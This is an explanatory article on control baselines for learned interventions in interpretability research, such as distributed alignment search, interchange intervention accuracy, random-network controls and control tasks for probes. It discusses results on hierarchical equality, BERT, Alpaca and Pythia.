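# Control baselines for learned interventions on neural network activations

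## How can an intervention on activations learn the behaviour it was meant to explain?

A neural network computes its output in layers, each producing a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer transforms. The vector of activations at one layer is a hidden state. In a language model, each hidden state belongs to one layer and one token position, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of its activations and overwrite any of them during a run, but finding out what they represent is much harder. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by proposing an algorithm that the network might follow, then looking among the activations for the algorithm's intermediate quantities, called high-level variables.

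Researchers can test whether part of a network's hidden state holds a variable from a proposed algorithm by editing that part. If it does, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. Since 2023, researchers have often located the part by training a map that carries out the edit. But a flexible enough map can produce the predicted output even in a network that has no such variable. Control baselines are checks meant to distinguish networks that have the variable from those that don't.

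### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Hierarchical equality, a small task from developmental and cognitive psychology, shows how the editing works. Given four objects, the task is to find the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). So (A, A, B, B) is True because both pairs match, (A, B, C, D) is True because neither does, and (A, B, C, C) is False. The natural algorithm computes a left equality L (whether x1 = x2) and a right equality R (whether x3 = x4), then compares them. Another algorithm computes only L and then does the rest in a single step, and a third carries x1 forward unchanged and does all the computation at the end. All three answer every input correctly, so checking outputs cannot distinguish them.

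The algorithm checks whether the first two items of an input match (L) and whether the last two match (R), then returns True if L and R are equal. The base, the input whose run is edited, is (A, A, B, B), where L and R are both true. The source, the input that provides the new value, is (A, B, C, D), where L is false. Replacing L in the base with the source's value makes the algorithm return False, which is the counterfactual label. The right answer to both inputs is True, so the network cannot produce False by repeating what it does on either of them.

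The corresponding operation on the network is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on the source input and saves the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds L. They then run it on the base input, overwrite the same part with the saved values and run the remaining layers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network outputs the counterfactual label. With two equally frequent answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

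It can be hard to know which part of the activations to overwrite, because a variable need not have its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q" from inputs coded 0 and 1. The first layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of p and q, and the output is True when the two activations add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Taking p from the source should make the output True. But combining the first neuron's activation from the source (0.60) with the second neuron's activation from the base (0.94) gives 1.54, so the network outputs False. Undoing the rotation first recovers p as the first coordinate. Replacing it with the source's value and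 rotating again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is True.

### Training the swap

In the toy network the right rotation is known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent:

1. Freeze the network's weights. Choose a layer and an intervention size k, the number of coordinates to swap for the variable.
2. Start from an arbitrary rotation φ. This is the alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a hidden state in new coordinates.
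3. Draw a base and a source, and work out the counterfactual label y′ from the algorithm.
4. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, which gives hidden states b and s. Apply φ to both, replace the first k coordinates of φ(b) with those of φ(s), and apply the inverse map φ⁻¹. The result is an edited hidden state b′.
5. Run the remaining layers from b′ and read off the probability of y′.
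6. Adjust φ so that y′ becomes more probable, and return to step 3.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the training pairs:

loss(φ) = − Σ log p(y′ | b′)

This loss contains no term for the variable. The only training signal is y′, the output the researcher wants. The loss gradient passes back through the frozen upper layers to φ, carrying information about which changes to the hidden state push the output towards True and which towards False. The map also gets information from b and s about how inputs differ at this layer. The map can use a connection that the network already makes between a difference in inputs and a change in output. But the same loss rewards a map that creates this connection when the network lacks it, so the intervention can learn the behaviour it was meant to explain.

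The first results on the hierarchical equality task looked excellent. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a trained three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. For the algorithm that computes both equalities, they obtained an IIA of 0.88 at the first layer with intervention size 1, and 1.00 with size 8. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. For the algorithm that carries x1 forward, DAS stayed close to 0.50, so it did not give every proposed algorithm a high score. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they are probably slightly inflated, though a 16-by-16 rotation has little capacity to memorise.

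The learned maps have since grown. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended DAS so that training also sets the intervention size, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. The basic method is still in use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) trains a low-rank orthogonal matrix on counterfactual labels, with the network frozen, to locate the variables of an addition algorithm in the language model Llama.

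### From rotations to neural networks

The six steps work for any invertible function φ that gradient descent can adjust, not just a rotation. The choice of function determines how much φ can compute by itself.

At the rigid end is the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, so that the search can only choose which of them to swap. A rotation can mix neurons but preserves lengths and angles. A general invertible linear map can also stretch and shear. What this adds is easiest to see when only one coordinate changes hands. For any linear map the edit then has the form

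b′ = b + v (w · (s − b))

where w is the direction along which the map reads the difference between source and base, and v the direction along which it writes that difference into the base. For a rotation, v and w are the same unit vector. For a general linear map they need only satisfy w · v = 1, so the map can read along one direction and write mostly along another, a freedom through which, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show, even linear maps can find false variables.

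A reversible neural network is at the flexible end of the range. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses one called a RevNet, which splits the vector into halves and alternately adds to each half a function of the other, so that subtraction undoes every step. With this map, the read and write directions can vary with the inputs, and adding layers or widening them makes the map more flexible.

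Sutter and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Swapping linear coordinates may miss variables with such shapes, which is a decent reason to use nonlinear maps. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with rotations, IIA for the two equalities dropped substantially at the third layer, as it had for Geiger and colleagues. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The third layer may hold both equalities in a curved form that rotations miss, or the RevNet may compute them from whatever the third layer still retains about the input. IIA doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it would be close to perfect under either.

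### A perfect score for any algorithm

If the alignment map is unrestricted, a match between an algorithm and a network could always arise because the map itself learned the behaviour. Sutter and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map gives a perfect match under every interchange intervention.

The five assumptions are fairly mild, and none requires the network to compute any variable of the algorithm. First, the set of possible inputs must be countable, which holds for strings of text and for digital images. Second, different inputs must lead to different hidden states at every layer, so that each layer keeps all the information about the input. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, provably meet this condition with probability one at random initialisation, ignoring rounding. Third, every answer must be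 reachable from every layer, meaning that some hidden state at that layer makes the remaining layers rank that answer strictly first. Fourth, the network must be deep and wide enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, one coordinate for each, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer. Fifth, the network must solve the task, because the algorithm solves it and an intervention that swaps nothing should leave the network's answer unchanged. In practice, maps also reached high IIA in networks that cannot do the task, including untrained ones.

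The proof constructs the map φ, which is in effect a lookup table. Suppose that hierarchical equality has just four inputs, one for each combination of L and R: AABB, AABC, ABCC and ABCD, numbered 1 to 4. The map writes an input's number into every coordinate of its rewritten hidden state. With two coordinates, AABB becomes (1, 1), AABC becomes (2, 2), ABCC becomes (3, 3) and ABCD becomes (4, 4). We then label the first coordinate as the one that holds L and swap its value between inputs.

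Four inputs make 16 base-source pairs. In four of them the source is the base, and the swap leaves the natural state untouched. The other 12 produce coordinates that no input has. With base AABB and source ABCD, for instance, the swap gives (4, 1). The definition of φ so far covers only the four natural states, so φ⁻¹(4, 1) is still open, and the builder of the map may choose it. The algorithm demands False here. The builder therefore picks some unused hidden state from which the remaining layers output False, and decrees that φ⁻¹ sends (4, 1) there. Eleven more choices of this kind complete the map. The full list of required answers is:

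| Base | Source AABB | Source AABC | Source ABCC | Source ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | True (natural) | True | False | False |
| AABC | False | False (natural) | True | True |
| ABCC | True | True | False (natural) | False |
| ABCD | False | False | True | True (natural) |

There are always enough unused hidden states to place every combination that the swaps produce. Any hidden state that ranks an answer strictly first is surrounded by a small region of states that also rank it first. This region contains uncountably many states, while the swaps produce only countably many combinations. The finished map is invertible, follows the rules of an interchange intervention exactly and scores 100%.

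Yet the network makes no comparisons. A 4 in the first coordinate means "the source was ABCD", not "x1 and x2 differ". The step from there to the right answer happens inside φ⁻¹, through the builder's choice of twelve hidden states. The network contributes only distinguishable inputs and some states that lead to each answer. The twelve open cells can be filled in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Each filling corresponds to an algorithm that answers the four original inputs correctly, and the same network aligns perfectly with all of them.

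If a network's hidden state consists only of L and R, its four natural states are the four combinations of two truth values. Each of the 16 swaps produces one of these states, so φ⁻¹ never receives a combination that doesn't occur naturally. Real hidden states hold much more than two truth values, and swapping a genuine variable in them will usually produce a new combination too. New combinations therefore don't prove that the intervention has learned the behaviour itself. The problem arises when the map is flexible enough to determine the network's answer for each new combination.

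The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent will find it from limited data or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. For n inputs, the table has n(n − 1) open cells, which is 999,000 for a thousand inputs. Their RevNet also failed at one of the three algorithms, the one that carries x1 forward. IIA stayed around 50%, apparently because the RevNet was too small, since further tests suggested that the hidden states do encode x1. But where their maps succeeded, they also scored well on test pairs kept out of training, which a lookup table alone could not do. Trained maps seem to fall somewhere between memorising answers and finding a variable, and we cannot tell where from IIA.

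### What a high score leaves open

The problem is older than neural networks. Early philosophical accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. A series of "triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that stricter criteria were needed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask which mappings to admit. In one of their examples, a circuit decides whether two equalities, L and R, have the same truth value. It computes L and the final answer, L = R, but never R. A mapping can recover R with a single comparison, because L = (L = R) is true exactly when R is. This step is invertible, so the circuit translates without loss into one that has both L and R as variables. Whether R was "in" the original circuit therefore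 depends on whether the mapping is allowed to make that comparison. They argue that such questions are best pursued through generalisation and prediction.

It helps to distinguish three claims about a learned intervention: the hidden state contains the information, the network uses that information, and the learned map itself performs the computation.

Researchers have long used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a variable from a hidden state, to test whether a network encodes that variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard objection that probes detect what a network encodes rather than what it uses. If every input has its own hidden state, then that state encodes, in this weak sense, everything that can be computed from the input, including L and R in the lookup-table example. Interchange interventions were supposed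 to establish the stronger claim that the network uses the variable, meaning that its later layers respond to the variable as the algorithm does. A fixed swap of a few chosen neurons gives some evidence for this. But when the swap is itself trained to produce the wanted outputs, IIA could be high because the learned map, rather than the network, produces the algorithm's behaviour. In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network.

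Even in less extreme cases, a learned intervention can score perfectly without showing that the network computes the variable in question. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in one word. DAS found a perfect alignment, with an IIA of 1.00, for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second (as "dog" entails "mammal"). They then trained another rotation within the part of the hidden state that DAS had found, and that part split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, with IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the network had computed the relation at that point. The first score alone could not distinguish this case from hierarchical equality, where the same test gave about 0.50 and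 the left equality looks like a variable in its own right.

### The score where there is nothing to find

The right comparison for an IIA is a control baseline, which is the score that the same procedure gets where there is nothing to find. Chance is the wrong comparison because it doesn't account for what the map can learn. "The same procedure" means the same class of map, intervention size, amount of training data, optimiser and scoring. The evidence for a variable is the margin over this baseline. An IIA of 95% is considerable evidence if the baseline is 55%, but very little if it is 93%.

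Méloux and colleagues take their title from a well-known case of this reasoning in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A dead salmon has no such responses, so the result had to come from the analysis itself, which did not correct for multiple comparisons. With a learned intervention, a false result can come from the capacity of the map, and no statistical correction for chance removes that problem.

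Wu and colleagues already included two comparisons in their study of Alpaca, but only the first is a control baseline in this sense. The model had to answer "Yes" if an amount of money lay between two bounds. The researchers trained their map at the tokens of the amount and also at the token just before its first digit, where the model has not yet read the amount and cannot have compared it with anything. Training at that earlier token applies the full procedure where there is nothing to find. For the second comparison, they replaced the trained rotation with a random one, which scored about 0.50 for the hypothesis that Alpaca checks the amount against each bound, and about 0.60 for the hypothesis that it works from the midpoint of the interval. The 0.60 makes the midpoint hypothesis's best trained score of about 0.72 less impressive. But a random rotation measures how often the wanted label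 comes out without training, so it can't show how much training can add.

A control network should lack what the intervention is meant to explain. Méloux and colleagues list several ways to make one with little compute, such as randomising all the weights, reinitialising a single block of layers, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each removes something different from the network, so a researcher has to pick the baseline that removes what the claim is about. Randomising all the weights tests whether a result depends on training at all, while reinitialising one block tests whether it depends on what that block learned.

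## What does the same intervention achieve in an untrained network?

The random-initialisation control applies a learned intervention to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from data. If the intervention can still make the network behave like the proposed algorithm, that result comes from the architecture, the inputs or the alignment map. Researchers using this control have obtained interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) ranging from the guessing rate to 100%.

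### Running the control

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a second network with the same architecture as the trained one. Draw its weights from the distribution that training started from, and leave them as they are.
2. Choose the same layer, token position, intervention size and class of alignment map.
3. Train the map on the same kind of base-source pairs until its loss has stopped falling, with a learning rate tuned for this network.
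4. Score both maps by the same rule on the same test pairs.
5. Repeat with several random seeds for the weights and for the map. Summarise both sets of runs in the same way, either by the mean or by the best run.

The trained network's margin over the untrained one is the part of the score that depends on training. Steps 3 and 5 are the easiest to neglect. If researchers tune the map for a week on the trained network but run it only once, with default settings, on the untrained one, a margin may appear even if training contributed nothing.

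The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where a saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, barely changed when the upper layers were randomized. They therefore could not have explained what those layers had learned, and the method was working much like an edge detector. Unlike Guided Backpropagation, a learned intervention has trained parts of its own, and researchers retrain it on every random network. The control therefore has to measure how far the intervention can adapt to an untrained network.

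### Rotations on random networks

Geiger and colleagues included a version of this control when they introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). Their untrained networks did no better than guessing at hierarchical equality. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the number of neurons per layer. Training the rotation raised IIA only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (Sheng-Wei Ming, 2026) reports their IIA as 0.64 for a layer of 4,096 neurons, 256 times the width of the input.

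Geiger and colleagues had predicted the rise, since more neurons give DAS more random structure to search through. They took the result as a check that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". That is a fair description of the small networks, but in the widest one DAS got more than a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The experiment also can't show how much of this came from random structure, because the rotation's free parameters increase with the layer's width, from 120 for 16 coordinates to about 8.4 million for 4,096.

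Alpaca's hidden states have exactly that width, so the reassuring result from 16 neurons doesn't apply to it. Wu and colleagues ran the control at this scale after reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated. They gave random weights to LLaMA-7B, the architecture behind Alpaca, and trained their version of DAS at its first layer. When checking an amount against two bounds, the untrained model had near 0% accuracy, since it can output any of tens of thousands of tokens and hadn't been trained to favor "Yes" or "No". With the trained map, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token position. Always giving the more frequent label would score 66%. In Alpaca, the best IIA was 90%, for the hypothesis that the model checks the amount against the lower bound.

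The map had learned to push probability towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and Wu and colleagues could also train it to push towards "dog" and "give". It could change which words the network produced but could hardly control when each one appeared. IIA also fell to 0% when they altered the prompts as they had for Alpaca, and again when they moved the map to a LLaMA with a different random seed. The failed transfer between seeds is weaker evidence than it looks, because directions learned in one network generally have no counterpart in another, so a map trained on Alpaca would presumably also fail in a separately trained copy.

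Wu and colleagues' control on a random model was smaller than the search it was meant to calibrate. They trained maps at seven layers of Alpaca, with three seeds each, and reported the best seed. For the random model, they describe only a run on the first layer. They conclude that the structure they found in the random model arose by chance, and that this may be more likely to happen in very large models.

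### Flexible maps on random networks

Maps that can compute more give very different results. Sutter and colleagues ran the control with RevNets, starting with the first layer of a 16-neuron network for hierarchical equality and the algorithm that computes both equalities. Before the network was trained, their most complex RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% (the best of five seeds) on randomly drawn test vectors it had not seen. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too. Results were similar on a second task, a logical formula over three equalities, where IIA was often above 80% in untrained networks.

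In these untrained networks, later layers were easier to align than earlier ones. A likely reason is that a map close to the output has to control it through fewer random layers. In trained networks, rotations align earlier layers more easily than later ones, and IIA falls to about 50% at the third layer.

The language-model results are more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task in which a text introduces two people and one gives something to the other. "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should be followed by "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The scoring compares only the two names, so guessing gives 50%. Sutter and colleagues trained RevNets at the middle layer of four models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. All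 four models reached perfect IIA with random weights.

Of the fully trained models, only the two larger ones can do the task. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller ones, but less well than with their untrained versions, so the margin over the control is negative for these two models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, which concentrates their hidden states along a few directions and makes the information harder for the map to extract.

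They also tested maps of different depths on the 410-million-parameter model at several points in its training. The model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer RevNet, IIA was near-perfect at every step, including step 0, so it doesn't show when the model learned the task. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequencies and mostly ignoring context. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training advanced. A rotation came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy over training.

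Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they write that they cannot justify this intuition formally. The rotation's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even the rotation may have learned some of the task.

These runs also show that a control can easily come out too low if the map is trained poorly. In the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed on a plateau between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of a run of about 7,800, then suddenly dropped. If Sutter and colleagues had stopped at step 5,000, the untrained model would have looked impossible to align. For the two smaller models, the maps converged only with higher numerical precision and a higher learning rate. The same problem can occur in trained networks. Of five copies of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different seeds, one learned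 the task but gave poor IIA even with complex maps, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that they trained the map badly.

### Randomising BERT from the top down

Ming's own experiments used rotations. Geiger and colleagues had found a perfect alignment in BERT on the entailment task but had not run the control there. Ming repeated the experiment at layer 9 (BERT has twelve layers, numbered from 0) with intervention size 256 and obtained IIAs of 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952 in three runs. In a BERT with random weights, the same procedure gave IIAs of 0.360 at intervention size 64, 0.385 at 128 and 0.393 at 256.

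This wide margin is the opposite of the RevNet result on Pythia. Training length may have contributed, since Ming's settings gave the rotation fewer than 1,900 steps, while the loss on the untrained Pythia fell only after 6,000. But Sutter and colleagues trained their rotations on Pythia for the full schedule, and these came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The class of map therefore seems the more likely explanation.

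Ming takes 0.50 as chance and describes the untrained scores as well below it. Scores that low are suspicious, because with two equally common labels a map could reach 0.50 by pushing every output towards one of them, and gradient descent should therefore do better than 0.39. A third class might explain the low scores. Ming started from a BERT already fine-tuned on a dataset with three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), but the sentences in this experiment use only two. If the classifier kept its third output, random answers would be right a third of the time.

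The scoring rule could also produce such a floor. Ming reports the network's task performance as F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and may have computed IIA in the same way. If a network gives the same answer to every input and the two labels are equally common, its F1 is 0.667 for the label it always gives and 0 for the other. The average is 0.333, which matches the task F1 that Ming reports for the fully random network. Both explanations fit Ming's tests on shuffled labels, which scored near 0.50, because those tests used the trained BERT, and a trained network still varies its answers between the two labels.

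The trained BERT's margin is large whichever chance level is right. But calling the untrained scores "below chance" is probably wrong. If chance is 0.33, they are slightly above it and rise with the intervention size, as they would if the rotation had a little success.

Ming then followed Adebayo and colleagues and randomised the trained BERT from the top, one layer at a time:

| Randomised so far | Task F1 | IIA at layer 9 |
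|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Down to layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Down to layer 9 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Down to layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Down to layer 7 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Down to layer 6, then further until everything is random | 0.333 | 0.328 to 0.416 |

According to Ming, the second row shows that the causal structure is in the hidden states and not in the classifier, but the rotation could also explain the result. With a random classifier, the network's own answers dropped to an F1 of 0.76, yet the edited hidden states still produced the counterfactual label about 95% of the time. A rotation trained on the intact network would be very unlikely to achieve this, so Ming presumably retrained it at each step. If so, the rotation made up for much of what the classifier had lost.

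The fourth row matters most for the claim that BERT uses these variables. Everything above layer 9 is random in this network, so the later layers have not learned to use the variables and the network cannot do the task. IIA is still 0.699, well above either candidate for the floor, because the hidden state at layer 9 retains what the lower layers learned and the rotation can be trained to steer the random upper layers with it. The trained BERT's IIA is about 0.25 higher than this network's and about 0.56 higher than the fully random network's. Most of the 0.56 margin therefore reflects what layer 9 encodes, and only 0.25 can count as evidence that the later layers use it.

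### Where the untrained score comes from

Random weights scramble the input but discard almost none of its information, since an untrained transformer almost certainly gives every input its own hidden state. To prove this, Sutter and colleagues fix two inputs and every weight except one. The two hidden states can then coincide only if the remaining weight equals one particular number, which has probability zero because initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. There are only countably many pairs of texts, and the probability that any of countably many probability-zero events occurs is still zero. The proof repeats this step for the embedding, attention and feed-forward parts of the transformer.

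The result concerns the hidden states at all token positions taken together, but researchers usually intervene at a single position. Sutter and colleagues conjecture that the property also holds for a single position, but have not proved it.

For hierarchical equality in an untrained network, the map, a RevNet, must itself compare x1 and x2 and put the result into the coordinates to be swapped. It must also learn from the gradient which hidden states the random upper layers turn into True and which into False, so that its inverse can send each swapped combination to a hidden state that gives the correct output.

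A rotation is less able to do this, because it can only pick out directions that are already there. But every neuron in a random layer computes some arbitrary nonlinear function of the input. A weighted sum of thousands of such functions may approximate the variable fairly well, which would explain why Geiger and colleagues saw IIA rise with width.

When the source and base are identical, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual answer. In a two-answer task, an untrained network gets about half of these cases wrong whatever the map does. Randomly drawn pairs almost never include such cases, which is how IIA can reach 100% in a network that cannot do the task. Researchers can easily detect this by reporting task accuracy next to IIA or by adding pairs with identical source and base.

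In the untrained Pythia model, the map succeeded when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested it on the same set of names, but failed when they tested it on a different set.

### What an untrained network does not match

A trained network differs from an untrained one in far more than the variable under test, including in the geometry of its hidden states. In their trained network for hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues measured the smallest distance between inputs that agree on both equalities, and the smallest distance between inputs that don't. The second distance is about twice the first at the input, and about 45 times the first at the third layer. Training has moved the inputs that the algorithm treats alike close together, so the details that distinguish them are harder to extract.

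A partly trained network can score higher than the finished one. For the algorithm that carries x1 forward, some alignment was possible during the first half of training, especially at the third layer, and then it faded. The finished network probably still encodes x1, so comparing IIAs here confuses whether a network holds a variable with how easily gradient descent can find a map for it.

The readout, the path from hidden state to answer, also differs. Wu and colleagues required "Yes" or "No" to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and an untrained network does not favour those two. Sutter and colleagues compared only the two names. This choice may explain part of the gap between a control score at the guessing rate and a perfect one, in addition to the difference between rotations and RevNets. Reports of a control on a language model should therefore state which tokens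 count as possible answers.

An untrained network also lacks everything else that training provides, such as representations of individual words, syntax and word frequencies. In a trained network that never computes the variable, a map may still use these representations to produce the wanted behaviour. Testing more fully random networks cannot rule this out, so researchers need controls that keep more of what the network learned.

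An early training checkpoint can serve as the control. At step 1,000, Pythia has learned word frequencies but cannot yet do indirect object identification. If a map works at this checkpoint and no better at the end of training, it has not located anything the model learned for the task. The eight-layer RevNet fails this test, while the rotation does well because its IIA rises with the model's accuracy. Models too small for the task can also serve as controls. The 31- and 70-million-parameter Pythias completed training without learning the task, and the RevNet still aligned the algorithm with both.

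Partly randomised networks, as in Ming's table, let a researcher choose which layers lose their training. To test whether later layers use a variable, the control should keep the trained layers up to the intervention and randomise those above it. To test whether a particular layer computes the variable, the control should randomise only that layer, which Ming's cumulative procedure cannot do for a layer in the middle. However, the trained layers above it then receive activations unlike those they were trained on, and a drop in IIA may reflect only this mismatch.

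A closer match still is a network trained to solve the same task by a different algorithm. Sutter and colleagues built such networks for their formula over three equalities, which one can compute in two ways:

- (x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6)
- x3 = x4 and (x1 = x2 or x5 = x6)

The two algorithms always agree on the answer but have different intermediate variables. During training, Sutter and colleagues swapped fixed groups of neurons in the second layer and trained the network to give the counterfactual labels of one of the algorithms. This forces the layer to hold that algorithm's variables. With rotations, that algorithm then reached a perfect IIA at the layer. The other algorithm reached about 0.75 in the network trained on the first algorithm and about 0.65 in the network trained on the second. With ten-layer RevNets, both algorithms had near-perfect IIA in both networks.

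These figures are among the most useful in the literature on this control because the right answer is known. They show that a rotation can distinguish two algorithms with identical outputs, but also that its baseline in a competent network can be 0.65 or 0.75, even though leaving every answer unchanged would score only 0.50. A researcher who found an IIA of 0.75 in another trained network and compared it with an untrained one near 0.50 could easily report a variable that isn't there.

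A random subspace of the trained network takes the least compute of any control, since it needs no training. Wu and colleagues' random rotation of Alpaca scored 0.53 at a location where the learned rotation scored 0.83. This control leaves the trained network intact, so geometry and readout match exactly, but it omits the training of the intervention, which could produce a false result.

Research on sparse autoencoders has run into the same problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents something a person can recognise. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, summarise two findings. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the directions received automated interpretability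 ratings close to those for trained transformers. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead randomised parts of the autoencoder, and it matched fully trained autoencoders on the standard measures, including one based on causal edits. Nobody trains sparse autoencoders towards counterfactual labels, so a method can score well with a random network or randomised parts even when it has no target behaviour to imitate. In that case, the measures themselves may be weak.

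### How many control networks are enough?

Most of these studies compare a trained network with a few untrained ones and leave the reader to judge the difference. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue for treating such comparisons as statistical tests. They view an explanation as an estimate, made from a network's activations and outputs, that has some uncertainty. Before accepting a finding, researchers should have to reject an explicit alternative, such as "a network with random weights would score as high".

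The simplest version of such a test needs only a ranking. Run the full procedure on n control networks and count how many of them, b, score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value, which is the probability of ranking so high if the trained network were just another draw from the controls, is

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

With five control networks, p cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the gap. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 requires at least nineteen controls. This is feasible for small models. Sutter and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a single GPU for all their Pythia experiments, including tuning.

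Ming's table gives a rough example. The nine networks with random weights from layer 7, or a lower layer, upwards scored between 0.328 and 0.416. The trained BERT scored 0.952, higher than all nine, which gives p = 0.1 by rank. But ranking ignores the size of the gap. The nine scores have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the trained BERT's score is about twenty standard deviations above the mean. The nine networks are not independent draws, because each one builds on the randomisation before it. They still show how much the control varies, and the gap is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

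The test only works if it compares the same statistic on both sides. Ming's 0.952 is the best of three runs with a mean of 0.905, while each control score appears to come from a single run. The gap here is wide enough that this makes no difference. It would matter for Wu and colleagues' comparison of 69% with 66%, because the best of many token positions will usually beat the guessing rate by a few points through chance alone.

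A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. With an eight-layer RevNet, the untrained Pythia already scores close to 100%, so a trained network can hardly score higher, and the test would fail even if the trained model held exactly the proposed variable. Such a failure means that the map is too flexible for IIA to be informative, and the researcher has to repeat the comparison with a weaker map before drawing any conclusion about the network.

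Passing a control rules out only the alternative explanation that the researcher chose to test. BERT's alignment with the entailment algorithm scores much higher than an alignment with a randomly initialized network. But that comparison does not show whether BERT represents the relation between two words or just the words themselves. Geiger and colleagues distinguished the two only by training a second rotation.

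## Can the intervention be trained to produce an arbitrary behaviour?

An untrained network is a rather distant comparison because it lacks everything that training provides. A control task instead keeps the trained network and changes the behaviour that the method has to produce. Researchers assign the labels arbitrarily, so the network has had no opportunity to learn them. If the method can also produce these labels, its success on the real task may owe more to the method's own training than to the network.

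### Random tags for words

Control tasks come from research on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so it can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training.

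Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it for probes of different sizes:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task. But the large probe also reached 92.8% on the control task, so it could have learned much of the real task by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its control score by 12 points and its real-task score by only 0.1. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

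A control task can also correct a misleading comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network leaves each word easy to identify, and that a probe can reach high accuracy by identifying the word. Words are harder to identify in ELMo's second layer, so the probe must have used other information there.

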